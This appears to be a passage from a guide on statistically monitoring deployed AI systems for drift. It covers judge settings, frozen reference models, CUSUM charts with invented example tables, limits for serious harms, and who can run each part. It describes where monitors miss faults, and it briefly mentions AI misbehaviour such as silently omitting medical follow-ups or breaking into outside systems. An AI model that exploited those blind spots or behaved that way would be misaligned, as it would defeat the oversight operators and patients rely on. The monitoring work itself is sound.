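The judge's settings can greatly change the results. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of three programs that write doctors' notes. Changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. The paper adds that an update by the judge's developer creates a new judge even if the name stays the same. A tester can avoid such updates by running an open-weight judge on their own machines.

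For step 4, let *y* be the live system's score this week and *r* the reference's, with y₀ and r₀ as their usual scores. The adjusted change is

A = (y − y₀) − b(r − r₀),

where *b* is the live system's loading divided by the reference's. This resembles the re-anchoring of Chatbot Arena votes, but it subtracts only the frozen reference. To keep shared faults visible, the tester doesn't subtract the live peers, but computes the same figure for them and uses it to interpret an alarm.

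### Measuring the loadings

The quiet period is good for measuring usual scores but poor for measuring loadings, because a tester can't see how systems respond to a shock without one. Regressing the live system's weekly changes on the reference's also gives a ratio that is too low when the reference's scores are noisy. In the earlier example, a true ratio of 1 would come out as 0.39, leaving most of a large shock in the result.

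A tester can instead create a shock on purpose. They can have a stricter judge re-mark the stored answers, or give every system a harder set of tasks, and see how many points each system loses. If both systems lose about 10 points, and each has attempted 2,000 ordinary and 2,000 hard tasks, the estimated ratio has a standard error of about 0.22. That error would turn a 5-point shock into a false change of about 1 point. If the stricter judge and the harder tasks give very different ratios, no single value of *b* will work, and the tester needs a reference more like the live system.

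### Testing every week

Suppose the live system attempts 350 tasks a week and the reference 1,750. If chance affects the two scores independently, the adjusted change has a standard deviation of about 3 points. The tester could raise an alarm whenever it falls below −4.9, which happens in 5% of weeks when nothing is wrong. But 5% a week adds up. The chance of at least one false alarm in 52 independent weekly tests is

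1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93.

A company that tracked 20 kinds of behaviour this way would run 1,040 tests a year and could expect 52 false alarms.

The statistical tests in Netflix's Kayenta were valid for a single use, but Lindon and colleagues found that developers ran them several times during a release, hoping to catch faults early. Lindon and colleagues replaced them with sequential tests, which, like Richter's betting test, stay valid however often they are run. Lindon and Malek's *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data* develops versions for counts, such as the number of errors, that allow for changing conditions.

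The simplest correction for the weekly monitor is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% for the whole year, the tester would have to ignore any fall smaller than about 9 points. The chance of detecting a true 10-point fall in a given week would then drop from 95% to about 60%, and the chance of detecting a true 3-point fall would drop from 26% to 2%.

### Adding up small changes

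A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart handles small, lasting declines much better. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page. To look for a decline, the tester computes

U = max(0, previous U − A − K)

each week, starting from zero, and raises an alarm when U exceeds a limit H. The allowance K absorbs ordinary variation, and the zero stops good weeks from building up credit that could hide a later fault. SigmaXL, a statistics program, by default sets K to half a standard deviation and H to five. Here, that means K = 1.5 and H = 15.

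In the following invented series, the live system usually scores 55% and the reference 50%, and *b* is 1.

| Week | Live system | Reference | Adjusted change | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 51% | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 51% | 49% | −3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 56% | 49% | +2 | 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | −5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 53% | 51% | −3 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 44% | 45% | −6 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 55% | 51% | −1 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 49% | 49% | −5 | 12.5 |
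| 9 | 50% | 51% | −6 | 17.0 |

The alarm went off in week 9, although no adjusted change exceeded 6 points. In week 6 the live system lost 11 points, but the reference also lost 5, so the test or the judge probably accounts for part of the fall. U was last at zero in week 3, which suggests that the decline began in week 4.

According to the manual for SAS, another statistics program, users can choose K and H based on the average run length, which is the expected number of measurements before an alarm. The next table compares the CUSUM with a rule that is applied to each week separately and has the same false alarm rate.

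| True fall | Separate weeks | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 930 weeks | 930 weeks |
| 3 points | 52 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 5 points | 12 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 10 points | 1.7 weeks | 2.3 weeks |

One false alarm in 930 weeks means about a 5% chance of a false alarm each year. The CUSUM detects small declines far faster than the other rule and large ones slightly more slowly, so it makes sense to use both and tighten each a little.

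A CUSUM also adds up any error in the usual scores. If the tester estimates them from 26 quiet weeks, the baseline for the adjusted change will typically be wrong by about 0.6 points. An error of that size in the wrong direction would cause a false alarm about every four years instead of every 18. A product that changes monthly never has 26 quiet weeks, but the tester can reach similar precision by running many more tasks soon after each release.

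*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting control limits from a fixed starting period if normal behaviour is stable, and from a rolling window if it drifts naturally. Since a rolling window can hide a slow decline, a safety monitor should keep the fixed limits in both cases.

### Reading the three series

When an alarm goes off, the tester looks at which of the three series has moved.

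| Live system | Live peers | Frozen reference | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Steady | A fault in the live system | The previous version, and the same model without its harness |
| Falls | Fall | Falls | Harder tasks or a stricter judge | Old answers that people have already scored |
| Falls | Fall | Steady | A real fault that the live systems share | Common suppliers, software and tools |
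| Steady | Rise or fall | Steady | A change in the peers | The peers' versions and settings |
| Steady | Steady | Falls | A fault in the reference's own set-up | Its machine and software |

Only the frozen reference distinguishes the second row from the third, but it can mislead. If the judge started to penalise a style common among newer models, the live scores would fall while an older reference's score stayed the same. Human reviewers should therefore mark a sample of answers before anyone concludes that the whole industry has got worse.

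Two causes can also occur together. In week 6 of the example, the raw scores match the second row, but the live system's score fell further than the reference's. The tester should then subtract the reference's change from the live system's change and examine what remains. Chance errors in the reference can also look like a shared fault, and a second reference would help rule this out. The tester should also examine each peer individually, because four peers may provide only as much evidence as one or two independent ones.

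Some faults don't show up in any of the monitored series. Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine a program that increasingly leaves follow-up instructions out of medical notes while the judge's scores hold steady. In research they cite, AI judges were little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians regularly review random cases, including those the judge has passed, and propose running a CUSUM on how often the clinicians disagree with the judge. Rising disagreement doesn't show whether the judge, the system or the mix of patients has changed, so they also propose having the judge re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have labelled.

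### The separate limit for serious harms

Averaging a serious harm with other results could hide it. Spinnaker lets a company mark a measure as critical, so that a bad result on it fails the whole canary test, however good the other scores are. An AI monitor could apply the same rule to harms such as breaking into an outside system. One confirmed case would be enough to raise an alarm, with no adjustment for peers or the reference.

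Routine sampling will usually miss the rarest harms. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says its replays can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a one in ten chance of including it. OpenAI still relies on targeted attacks by testers for such cases.

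Operators should decide how to respond before the first alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and feature suspension as possible responses. A confirmed break-in would justify immediate suspension, but a slow loss of coding accuracy probably calls for an investigation first. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that switching off a faulty judge can remove a safeguard if the judge was blocking unsafe answers.

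### Cost and retired versions

With four peers at 350 tasks each, the example requires 3,500 runs a week. MarginLab's estimate for coding tasks works out at $2–3 a run, or $7,000–10,500 a week if every system cost the same. Short questions would be much cheaper. The reference accounts for half of the runs. Cutting it to 350 would save 1,400 runs but make the adjusted change noisier, so detecting a 3-point fall would take about 15 weeks on average instead of 10. It may be better to test the peers less often instead, since they mainly help explain an alarm.

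Each time a provider retires a hosted reference model, linking the record to a replacement adds error. With four weeks of overlap and 1,750 tasks a week for each model, the error is typically 0.8 points after one replacement and 1.7 points after four replacements. An open-weight model on the tester's own machines avoids this error because a provider can't retire it. It will still become less useful if the tasks grow so hard that it fails nearly all of them, because its score can then hardly fall further when the judge becomes stricter or a batch is harder.

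### Who can run each part

| Part of the monitor | Developer | Business customer | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live product and rivals' public models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight frozen reference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withdrawn version of a closed model | Yes, if it kept the weights | No | No |
| Canary release | Yes | Only for its own harness | No |
| Recent real conversations | Its own users' | Its own staff's or customers' | Public collections only |
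| The model's full reasoning | Yes | Generally no | Generally no |

The developer is best placed to compare a model with its past, but outsiders can compare public models with one another almost as easily as the developer can. Outsiders mostly lack realistic material. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Williams and colleagues report that forecasts based on WildChat missed the true rate of misbehaviour by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent conversations. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the model's reasoning from the grader made forecasts of misaligned behaviour only somewhat worse. The errors were far larger for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, which are rare in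 WildChat.

Public conversations also let researchers compare developers, who can't share their users' private data with one another. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but a judge from another company would have been a better check.
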